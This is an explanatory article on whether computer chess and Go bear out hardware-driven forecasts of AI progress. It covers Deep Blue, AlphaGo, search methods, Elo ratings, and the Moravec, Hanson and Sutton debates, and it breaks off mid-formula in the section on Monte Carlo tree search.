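# Computer chess and Go as tests of hardware-driven forecasts of machine performance

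## The two games, how playing strength is measured, and what a hardware forecast claims

Computer chess and computer Go are the fields of building programs that play the two games. Work on computer chess goes back to 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon published a paper on how to program a computer to play. Both games are useful for comparing machines with people because the rules are exact, every game ends in a definite result, and human opponents of every strength are available. They have also become test cases for hardware-driven forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Such a forecast estimates how much computing power a machine achievement needs, then extends the trend in computer speed to predict the year that power will be available. Chess and Go have long records of both machine speed and playing strength, so anyone can compare these forecasts with what happened.

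IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 in a six-game match played in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997 (a win counts one point, a draw half). IBM's own account, *Deep Blue*, describes this as the first time a computer had defeated a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. The machine was a supercomputer with special-purpose chess chips, and it examined about 200 million positions per second. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in February 1996.

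AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in a match in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's running record of the match, describes Lee as the best player of the previous decade. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. For that earlier match, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) lists 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many arithmetic operations at once. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) treats the exact number of processors used against Lee as unknown.

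### Game trees and search

A chess or Go program chooses a move by looking ahead through a game tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch leading to a new position with branches of its own. A ply is one move by one side, so a move by White and a reply by Black make two plies. The branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position, about 35 in chess and about 250 in Go. Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and score by surrounding territory.

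If every position offers W moves, the tree has W^D positions at a depth of D plies. In chess that means 35 positions after one ply, 1,225 after two and about 1.5 million after four. Silver and colleagues put the length of a game at about 80 plies in chess and 150 in Go, so the number of possible move sequences has 124 digits for chess and 360 for Go. No program can search all of these sequences, even on a faster computer.

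A program therefore stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without searching further. Chess programs usually score in hundredths of a pawn. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives typical values of 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, around 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen, with adjustments for factors such as mobility and king safety. The program then carries the scores back up the tree using minimax. It takes the highest score among the branches when it is the program's turn to move and the lowest when it is the opponent's, assuming the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. The score at the root is the best result the program can guarantee, to the extent that its evaluation function is accurate.

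Plain minimax visits every position. Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with far less work by skipping lines that cannot change the choice of move. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees it a score of 3. It then tries a second move, and the first opposing reply it checks limits its score to 2. The second move is therefore worth at most 2, so the program can reject it without checking the other replies.

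The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. It is greatest when the best move comes first at every position, since one good reply is then enough to dismiss each inferior move. For that case Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives the number of positions at the bottom of the tree, which the computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore had proved to be

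$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

where the brackets round half the depth up and down to a whole number. At even depths this is about twice the square root of the full tree.

| Depth in plies | Chess, full tree | Chess, alpha-beta best case | Go, full tree | Go, alpha-beta best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 62,500 | 499 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | 3.9 billion | 124,999 |
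| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 | 244 trillion | 31 million |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million | 15 quintillion | 7.8 billion |

A machine that examines 200 million positions per second and takes three minutes over a move examines 36 billion positions. In chess, that is enough to search 6 full plies without alpha-beta and 12 with alpha-beta at its best. In Go, it is enough for 4 plies and 8. These figures are idealised because they count only the positions at the bottom of the tree and assume that scoring a position takes the same amount of computing in both games, while real programs also follow captures and other forcing lines beyond the nominal depth. Still, they show that with good move ordering, each extra ply takes about 6 times as much computing in chess and about 16 times as much in Go.

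Go was difficult for programs because of its depth and also because its positions were hard to evaluate. A chess program can evaluate a position roughly but usefully by counting pieces. Nobody had found a comparably quick rule for Go, where all stones are alike and their worth depends on the pattern around them. Silver and colleagues note that alpha-beta search reached superhuman strength in chess, checkers and Othello but was not effective in Go. Go programmers turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by sampling continuations, and AlphaGo combined that search with neural networks.

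### Elo ratings and dan ranks

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, after Arpad Elo, who devised the system in the United States in the 1950s. The World Chess Federation adopted it in 1971. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives just under 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Regan lists the usual reference points: 2200 for a master, 2500 for a grandmaster, and 2800 for a level that only 11 players had reached when he wrote.

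The formula also works in reverse, converting a match score into a rating difference. Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov, or 0.583 per game, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 58 points. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat give Kasparov's rating at the time as 2820, so Deep Blue performed at about 2880.

That number is very uncertain. Deep Blue lost game 1, won games 2 and 6, and drew the other three. Results this scattered give a standard error of about 0.15 on the average score, so a rough 95% range for the true expected score is 0.28 to 0.88. Deep Blue could have been anywhere from 160 rating points below Kasparov to 350 above him. Narrowing the range to 50 points either way would take somewhat more than a hundred games.

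The games themselves also give reason for caution about the result. Kasparov resigned game 2 in a position where he could have forced a draw by perpetual check, a line slightly deeper than Deep Blue had searched. Had he seen it, and had the other results stood, the match would have ended 3–3 and Deep Blue would have had no lead instead of one of 58 points. In game 6 he blundered on his seventh move, in a well-known opening, and resigned after 19. Schaeffer and Plaat did not accept that the match had shown Deep Blue to be better than the best human. They thought Kasparov had played better chess but failed to convert his chances, and noted that the machine had yet to prove itself against other top grandmasters, whose styles might have suited it less. The same caution applies to AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 points but comes from five games against one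 opponent.

Go has an older system of ranks. Learners hold kyu grades, which count down to 1 kyu as they improve. The amateur dan grades come next and count up from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. Fan Hui was a professional 2 dan. Janjevic (2016) reported in *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* that AlphaGo received an honorary 9-dan title, the highest rank in the game, after the match in Seoul. Players of unequal rank can even out a game with handicap stones, which give the weaker player free moves at the start.

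Researchers also compute Elo ratings for Go programs. On the scale that Silver and colleagues used, a player rated 230 points above an opponent wins 79% of their games. That gap is roughly one amateur dan on the KGS Go server, where many programs and amateurs play. They fixed the scale by setting Fan Hui's rating at 2,908. A Go rating of 2,900 is therefore not equivalent to a chess rating of 2,900, even though both use the same formula, and comparisons of the two games have to use rating differences within each game.

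### Units of computing speed

Forecasters and programmers have measured computing speed in several units. MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, counts the elementary steps of a general-purpose processor. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it in his forecasts. FLOP per second counts floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with fractional parts. It suits neural networks because they spend nearly all their time on such arithmetic. Chess programmers use positions per second.

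There is no fixed rate for converting positions per second into MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Deep Blue's chips evaluated positions in circuits designed for chess, so its speed in MIPS depends on how many ordinary instructions each position is assumed to require. The computation per position also varies. AlphaGo's policy network, the neural network that proposes likely good moves, took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, 1,500 times as long as the 2 microseconds taken by a simpler pattern-matching rule in the same program. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Judged by positions per second, AlphaGo would look far weaker than Deep Blue, which was built almost twenty years earlier.

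All of these units measure speed during play. Play-time compute is the computation a program uses to choose its moves during a game, and it depends on both speed and the time allowed. Training compute is the computation used beforehand to fit a program's neural networks. Deep Blue's programmers and the grandmasters who advised them largely designed its evaluation function by hand, so play-time compute accounts for most of the computation the machine needed.

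A forecast stated purely in terms of computing speed during play leaves out the computation used for training, which was substantial for AlphaGo. DeepMind ran 50 GPUs for about three weeks to teach the policy network to predict human moves, for another day to improve it through games against earlier versions of itself, and for a week to train the value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. That comes to about 35,000 GPU-hours. A two-hour game on the 176 GPUs used in the Fan Hui match takes about 350 GPU-hours, so training took as much GPU time as about a hundred such games. This doesn't include the computation for the 30 million self-play games that supplied the value network with examples.

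### The three links in a hardware forecast

A hardware forecast joins an estimate of how fast computing power will grow to an estimate of how performance rises with computing power, and it needs a decision about what level of performance counts as human. For a game with ratings, the three links fit into one line:

$$\text{years to wait} = \frac{R^{*} - R_{0}}{s \times g}$$

Here R₀ is the rating of today's best program, R* is the rating that counts as human level, s is the number of Elo points gained from a tenfold increase in computing power, and g is the number of tenfold increases per year.

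Thompson and colleagues supply values for chess from a history of programs between 1957 and 2019. The computing power these programs used grew by 38% a year, which makes g about 0.14, or one tenfold increase every seven years. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 points. The Deep Blue team had assumed 200 when it planned its hardware. A program at the grandmaster threshold of 2500 would take 11.4 years to reach Kasparov's 2820 at 200 points per tenfold increase, and 9.4 years at 242. If human level means grandmaster strength, the program has already reached it.

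Each of the three inputs depends on a judgement. Computing power grows both because chips get faster and because people decide to spend more money, and Thompson and colleagues found that designers had spent enough to increase their computing power faster than the underlying hardware improved. A forecaster who extends only the trend in chip speed will miss the jump when a company decides to build a supercomputer for one match. The gain per tenfold increase in computing power comes from a historical correlation. Programs improved over the same years that machines got faster, so some of the 242 points may be due to better programming. The forecaster must also extend the straight line beyond the data. A rating at least gives a number for the human level. For tasks without a rating scale, forecasters have instead used estimates of the human brain's computing power, which is a much bolder step.

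A fair test of such a forecast requires a prediction made before the event, because afterwards it is too easy to choose a threshold and a machine that make the curve pass through the right year. The forecast must also specify the hardware and the time per move, because a program's playing strength depends on both. At five seconds a move, AlphaGo was rated 2,890 on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, and 3,140 on the larger distributed system used in the Fan Hui match. Finally, the outcome must be something that both sides can measure.

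A well-known bet on computer chess meets only part of this test. In 1968 the Scottish master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978, and he won. The bet had a date and a clear outcome, but it didn't include a machine speed. It tested Levy's sense of how fast the whole field was moving, so the result doesn't support any conclusion about hardware.

Even a forecast that meets all the conditions can get the date right for the wrong reasons, because errors in the links can cancel. Suppose the forecaster who expected to wait 11.4 years finds that computing power went through twice as many tenfold increases per year as expected, but that each brought 100 points instead of 200. The product in the formula is unchanged, so the program reaches 2820 on time. The forecaster would take this as confirmation, and would then make wrong predictions as soon as the growth of computing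 power returned to its old rate.

Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, recalls a 1990 forecast by Feng-hsiung Hsu, later one of Deep Blue's designers, and his colleagues that a machine examining 1 billion positions per second would search 14 to 15 plies deep and have a rating of 3400. Deep Blue ran at a fifth of that speed in 1997. At 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, this would reduce the predicted rating by about 140 points, to about 3260. The match result suggests a rating of about 2880, with a 95% range that extends up to roughly 3170. The forecast therefore greatly overestimated the rating that a given speed would produce, but Deep Blue still beat Kasparov because winning a six-game match against him required a rating much lower than 3400.

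## The view that hardware sets the date

Ten months after Deep Blue's win, Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) that AI programs improve at the rate researchers get faster computers. He predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. This prediction concerns only hardware, so it gives a date for human-level AI only if suitable programs are ready at about the same time.

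Moravec's first evidence came from robot vision. Programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, complicated grey patches at 10 MIPS, and a road at 100 MIPS. Other programs could find three-dimensional objects in clutter, but took about an hour at 10 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS the same work would take about four seconds, fast enough to be somewhat useful to a robot.

### From the retina to the whole brain

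To estimate how much computing power the brain has, Moravec compared the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with vision programs that do a similar job. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images per second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

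$$10^{6} \times 10 \times 100 = 10^{9} \text{ instructions per second} = 1{,}000 \text{ MIPS}$$

The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying his estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina by this ratio gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

An advantage of this method is that it doesn't require a theory of how neurons compute. *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998) collects Moravec's exchanges with readers, one of whom objected that he had ignored possible computation inside individual neurons. Moravec answered that he had started from what the whole retina does, so the estimate covers every mechanism that contributes to the retina's function.

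The step from the retina to the rest of the brain is less secure. Another reader, the neural-network researcher Anders Sandberg, pointed out that the retina is flat and highly optimised, so it may not represent other brain tissue. He also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by that ratio would give 1 million to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg's own estimate, which counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS. Moravec defended scaling by volume, arguing that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one and so should maximise computation per unit of volume. Much later, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an investigation in which it judged 10^15 floating-point operations per second more likely than not to be enough. That is ten times Moravec's number, though in a different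 unit.

Disagreements of this size matter less than they seem to, because computing power grows exponentially. Moravec found that the power available for a given price had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. A personal computer of 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so it needed to become about a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings. Doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months give 2017, 2027 and 2037. Moravec himself predicted that home computers would reach the required speed before 2030. If his estimate of the brain's computing power were too low by a factor of ten, the date would be only 3.3 doublings later, or between three and seven years.

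The date when a machine reaches a given level of performance depends mainly on how much someone is willing to pay for the machine. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec describes how his forecasts had changed since the 1970s.

| Time of forecast | Operations per second to match the brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
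| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories could command | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Between the first forecast and the last, the estimate for the brain rose a hundredfold, adding about 7 doublings, and the budget fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, adding more than 20. Moravec chose the lower price because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do the work of one person. He expected supercomputers to pass his threshold within about a decade of 1998, some twenty years before home computers, so anyone checking the forecast has to decide which kind of machine counts.

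### Chess as support for the estimate

In chess a company did pay for a supercomputer, and Moravec used the result to check his estimate. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so to match Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second an ordinary computer would have needed

$$2 \times 10^{8} \times 1.6 \times 10^{4} = 3.2 \times 10^{12} \text{ instructions per second} \approx 3 \text{ million MIPS}$$

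Nearly all of Deep Blue's speed came from its special-purpose chips. Deep Blue's general-purpose processors supplied only about 1,000 MIPS.

Three million MIPS is about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to the "strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of 1/30, though he doubted that many other people could. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov played at about the same level, he concluded that the match supported his retina-based estimate.

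This is fairly weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency independently. Moravec's mid-1980s estimate of 10 million MIPS would imply an efficiency of about 1/3, and Sandberg's 10 billion would imply about 1/3,000. It's hard to say which figure is most plausible. The efficiency could even be above 1 if Kasparov's way of choosing moves needed less computation than Deep Blue's. The match fits the Moravec estimate that implies 1/30, but it also fits estimates that differ from it by large factors. Later chess programs allow a more direct test of the 1/30 figure.

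### The "big freeze"

Moravec expected readers to find his forecast rash because, by his reckoning, fifty years of AI research had barely brought machines to the level of an insect. He thought progress had been slow because AI researchers had gone without faster computers for thirty of those years. During this "big freeze", as he called it, the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computing power in general grew a hundred-thousandfold.

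The freeze in computing power occurred because AI groups bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones as prices fell. In the 1960s they worked on machines such as the PDP-6, which cost a few million dollars and ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. For most of the 1970s they used the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought VAX computers for $100,000, and by the middle of the decade individual researchers had $10,000 Sun workstations. Both machines provided about 1 MIPS, as did a $1,000 personal computer by 1990. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) attributes the shrinking budgets to the decline of the generous defence funding that followed the launch of Sputnik.

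After 1990, buying cheaper machines could save little more money, so further advances in chips went into speed. AI programs had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. During those years, programs began to read printed text and recognise continuous speech, and robots drove across the country. Moravec took this progress as evidence that earlier programs had lacked sufficient computing power.

Computer chess avoided the freeze because it was good publicity. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel sponsored it at various times after 1960, and programmers ran their programs on some of the fastest machines in existence. According to Moravec, the Control Data and Cray computers were often being tested before delivery to weapons laboratories. The rating of the best chess program rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997.

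If Moravec's history is right, the slow progress of AI from 1960 to 1990 counts less against a hardware-driven forecast, because most AI programs in those decades didn't run on faster computers. Chess programs did, and they went from very weak play to beating the world champion.

But chess differed from the rest of AI in other ways too. Moravec noted that its prestige attracted talented programmers and machine designers as well as expensive computers. He credited its progress partly to stored openings and endings, careful adjustment of the evaluation function, and "a handful of good ideas" that researchers picked out from a larger number by trial and error. He gave most weight to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that programs could explore. That increase came from better programming as well as faster chips, so comparing chess with other fields can't show how much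 hardware achieved by itself.

### Hanson's objections and Moravec's replies

The economist Robin Hanson questioned the link between hardware and progress in AI by asking whose computers were supposed to determine the pace of progress. If it was the typical researcher's computer, funders could speed up AI greatly by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the fastest computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to show how fast that computer had been between 1960 and 1990. Hanson believed some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, which were large parallel computers, before 1990.

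Moravec replied that AI laboratories had never had enough money for a serious supercomputer, and that leading figures such as John McCarthy hadn't thought they needed one. A few laboratories did receive Connection Machines, but he had found them nearly useless. In 1992 he tried about half a dozen ways of running his robot program on one with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so much time communicating that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS from his desktop workstation. His reply answers the factual part of the objection reasonably well, although it relies heavily on his own experience.

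Moravec had more trouble with the suggestion about dismissing researchers. He calculated that concentrating all the equipment in 1% of laboratories would multiply their computing power by 100 and gain them about seven years, but guessed that the political fallout would cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, the remaining laboratories would still be ahead after the cut. Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but maintained that computing power set the pace under the conditions of the time.

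He followed this with a simple model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing power halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, the hardware is ready in year 20. If funders dismiss some of them and give each of the others k times as much computing power, it is ready in year

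$$T = 20 - \log_{2} k$$

Moravec considered 500 researchers with twice the power (year 19), 125 with eight times the power (year 17) and 10 with a hundred times the power (year 14, after rounding up). He didn't believe that 10 people could make the necessary discoveries by year 14. Much of the progress in computing had depended on luck, he wrote, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

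The model explains why Moravec didn't recommend firing nearly everyone, but it adds a second condition. Human-level AI now arrives only once the hardware is powerful enough and researchers have made the discoveries they need. Moravec calculated when the hardware would be ready and assumed that 1,000 researchers would finish by then. Hanson said that the model needed an estimate of how many trials were necessary, what each would cost, and how the number of successful trials varied with both researchers and machines. He added that if large teams were as efficient per person as small ones, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec's reply therefore leaves open whether hardware sets the date.

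Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of fields. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought processing power was the main obstacle, and had worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. Progress in the first group of problems doesn't show that faster machines would also bring progress in the second.

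Moravec answered that McCarthy and other pioneers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to build intelligence from conscious reasoning alone. He argued that most human ability is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether programs would acquire that knowledge as fast as hardware improved. Moravec acknowledged that large AI systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, and hoped that a commercial robotics industry would pay for it. This guess about future investment gave no particular reason to expect knowledge to grow as fast as computing power.

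Moravec's reply is stronger for perception. In *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay from April 2000, he granted that existing computers could seem fast enough for reasoning and lacking only the right ideas, but he called this view "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of data per second. By his estimate, a 1 MIPS computer had a thousandth of the power needed just to keep up with the retina, and knowing more facts wouldn't have closed that gap. I think Hanson's objection still holds, though, for problems limited by knowledge.

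In the same commentary, Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, wrote that speed was only one necessary condition and that an intelligent machine also needed the proper structure. He thought that structure had been relatively simple to find in chess but was already much harder to find in Go. Moravec responded by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence, given that its brain is only 1,000 times smaller. This is a good argument that scale is necessary, which Duch had not denied.

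### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, made a more general argument two decades later in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He claimed that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin". He reasoned that over the few years of a research project, the available computing power seems roughly fixed, so adding human knowledge to a program looks like the best way to improve it. Over a somewhat longer period, computing power grows enormously, and a method that can use all of it overtakes the program with built-in knowledge. That knowledge can also get in the way by making the program more complicated and less suited to general methods.

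Sutton read both games this way. In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov. In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or special features of the game. Those efforts, he wrote, "proved irrelevant, or worse" once programs searched effectively at scale. He also thought it important that Go programs learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving indefinitely as computing power grows, and found the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision.

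The emphasis on learning partly answers Hanson's objection to Moravec about knowledge. Nobody had written down a good rule for judging Go positions, but AlphaGo's value network learned to judge them from self-play games. DeepMind's computers generated the knowledge, so a problem that had been limited by knowledge came to depend largely on computing power. This worked partly because the rules of Go determine who has won every game, so a program can produce as many correctly labelled examples as its computers allow. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asked how large the set of problems similar enough to search and learning is, which Sutton doesn't answer in his essay.

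Sutton's summary also understates how much human knowledge the winning programs used. Grandmasters helped design Deep Blue's evaluation function, and AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of human players. The two matches are good evidence that large-scale search and learning beat approaches that relied mainly on human knowledge, but weaker evidence that human knowledge was irrelevant at the time.

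The essay also doesn't contain a dated forecast. Its claim about which methods win in the long run could be true whether the win takes five years or fifty. Sutton had given dates in an earlier set of slides, *Creating Human-level AI* (Sutton). There he reproduced Moravec's chart of computing power per dollar and put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. For Go, he extended the recent trend in the strength of the best programs instead of using computer speed, and predicted a computer world champion in 2025, nine years after AlphaGo beat Lee.

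The hardware view still has firm supporters. Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, calls his version "The Compute Theory of Everything", and Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, refers to Moravec's "vindication".

### Are search and learning discoveries too?

An obvious objection to Sutton is that people had to invent the general methods. Faster chips did not by themselves produce alpha-beta search, Monte Carlo tree search or a way to train deep neural networks. In Sutton's own account of speech recognition, massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". If the means is found late, the achievement will be late even if the hardware is ready.

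McCarthy had raised a similar point decades earlier. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (JMC, 1976) that this was "simply false", and doubted that existing ideas would necessarily be enough even with a billion times more processing power. Go suggests that his doubt was justified. Each extra ply in Go multiplies the work of alpha-beta search by about 16 even with perfect move ordering, so a computer a billion times faster would look only seven or eight plies further ahead, and it would still have no good way to evaluate the positions it reached.

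Supporters of the hardware view can reply that faster machines lead to the discoveries. Moravec argued this in 1976 by analogy with aircraft. With a powerful enough engine, even a badly designed aeroplane will fly, and engineers then learn aerodynamics by flying it and modifying it. Similarly, researchers with fast computers can run competing schemes, see which work, and improve them. His 1998 paper gives an example from text recognition. The good programs of the late 1980s used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and programs that learned typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS.

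Hanson later took a version of this idea seriously. The Overcoming Bias post *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* notes that algorithms in several fields had improved at roughly the same rate as hardware. On one production-planning problem, solution speed rose 43-millionfold in 15 years, with processors contributing a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000. One possible explanation is that researchers always have plenty of ideas but can explore most of them only when computers become fast enough. Another is that they already know better algorithms, but the overheads are too large for small machines. In either case, a forecast based on hardware could get the date about right even if algorithms supplied half of the improvement or more. Hanson presented this as a hypothesis and suggested testing it by checking whether algorithms for serial processors improve more slowly,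 as they should now that gains in those processors' speed have slowed.

The argument continued in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an essay attacking forecasts based on the brain's computing power. Carl Shulman, who writes about AI forecasting, defended the focus on hardware, arguing that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people working on AI by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that algorithms change even when the number of researchers stays constant, because the same people keep finding new ones. She asked whether Shulman really thought that alpha-beta search could match AlphaGo given a reasonable advantage in computing power.

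Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, proposed that each algorithm has a range within which more computing power helps a lot, and beyond which returns diminish steeply. On this view, a new algorithm mainly extends that range. I think this is the most defensible form of the hardware view, since it accounts for old methods that stop working and still gives computing power the central role. But it holds only if researchers find each new method soon after machines can run it. Kosoy also noticed this assumption, and doubted that a smooth relation between computing power and performance would persist across very different algorithms.

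If researchers take longer, the result is a hardware overhang, a period when existing machines could reach a level of performance but nobody knows how to program them to do it. Faster machines may help researchers find the method, but the hardware trend no longer predicts when they will. A hardware-driven forecast can therefore be accurate to within a few years only if overhangs usually last no longer than that.

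## The view that algorithms set the date

The opposing view is that machines reach a milestone when someone finds a method that works, and that faster computers add little until then. Go is the best example. Its programs ran on better processors every few years, but their largest gains came after programmers began adopting Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 and after DeepMind later combined it with neural networks in AlphaGo.

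### Why the chess method failed in Go

Alpha-beta search had two problems in Go, the width of the tree and the lack of a quick rule for scoring positions. The 9 by 9 board, on which beginners often play, helps show which mattered more. Rémi Coulom pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that Go on this board has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many legal moves per position. If the width of the tree had been the main problem, chess methods should have worked there, but they failed to produce a program stronger than experienced human players.

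The main remaining problem is evaluation. A chess program can extend its search until no captures are pending, and a piece count is then fairly reliable. Coulom noted that most Go positions are still unsettled even when neither side can capture anything immediately, so the search has no natural place to stop.

A Go player captures stones by surrounding them, so the value of a group depends on whether it has room to survive. Its survival may depend on moves far ahead and on stones far away. The simplest case is the ladder, in which one player chases a few stones diagonally across the board and threatens to capture them at every move. The chase fails if it runs into a stone of the defender's colour and succeeds if it reaches the edge. A stone in one corner can therefore change the result of a fight in the opposite corner. An evaluation function that uses only the stones near the fight will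 get the result wrong, and working out every fight on the board would make the function slow.

### Hand-written programs before 2006

Thompson and colleagues trace computer Go to Albert Zobrist's 1970 dissertation. For most of the next 35 years, programmers hand-coded their knowledge of the game as patterns that suggest good moves and small searches that check whether a group can survive. From about 1990, a growing number of them did this full time, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which compiles the results of public games between people and leading programs.

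At the end of 1997 the leading Go program, Handtalk, played three Taiwanese *insei*, young players training to become professionals. They were roughly amateur 6 dan and gave the program 11 handicap stones. Handtalk won two of the three games, which puts it at about 6 kyu, the level of a fairly ordinary club player. GNU Go, which Silver and colleagues chose to represent search methods older than MCTS, later reached 5 kyu on the KGS server. The comparison is rough because the two ranks come from different rating systems and GNU Go wasn't necessarily the strongest hand-written program. Still, it suggests that hand-written programs improved very little while processors became many times faster.

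computer-go.info makes the same point about a shorter period. Processor power was doubling every two years, but from about 2000 to 2006 the extra power had little effect on Go programs, while chess programs used it to search deeper. The page presents this as a judgement and doesn't cite an experiment.

The width of the tree explains only part of the difference. Six years at that rate is three doublings, or a factor of 8. With perfect move ordering, this adds about 1.2 plies in chess and 0.75 in Go. The larger difference is in how much an extra ply improves play, because searching slightly deeper helps little if the program misjudges the positions it reaches. GNU Go's programmers had evidently found little use for a faster machine, since the program used about 22 seconds for a whole game in games that Coulom ran on the small board.

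### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo methods avoid the need for an evaluation function by playing quick, mostly random moves for both sides from a given position until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. The share of these random games, called playouts, that one side wins is an estimate of its chances, and calculating it requires hardly any knowledge of Go.

A simple version gives every legal move the same number of playouts and picks the one with the best results. Coulom, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, notes that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of playouts, so a precision of 0.01 takes about 10,000 of them. With 250 legal moves, the total is 2.5 million. AlphaGo's playouts, on much later hardware, ran at about 1,000 per second on each processor thread, so a single thread would need about 42 minutes to choose one move. The choice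 might still be bad, because random opponents often overlook the right reply, which makes a move with a crude threat look excellent.

MCTS deals with both problems by building a search tree from the playouts themselves. It repeats four steps for as long as the program has time:

1. Selection. The program starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree it has stored so far. At each position it prefers moves that have done well, but also gives some chances to moves it has rarely tried.
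2. Expansion. When it reaches the edge of the stored tree, it adds a new position.
3. Simulation. It runs a playout from there to the end of the game.
4. Back-up. It adds the result to the records of every move on the path it followed, so the next selection can use it.

When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most playouts. This is safer than playing the move with the best win rate, which might be due to luck in a small number of playouts.

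The selection step needs a rule for dividing playouts between good moves and neglected ones. The best-known version is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. It gives move *i* the score

$$\frac{W_i}{N_i} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_i}}$$

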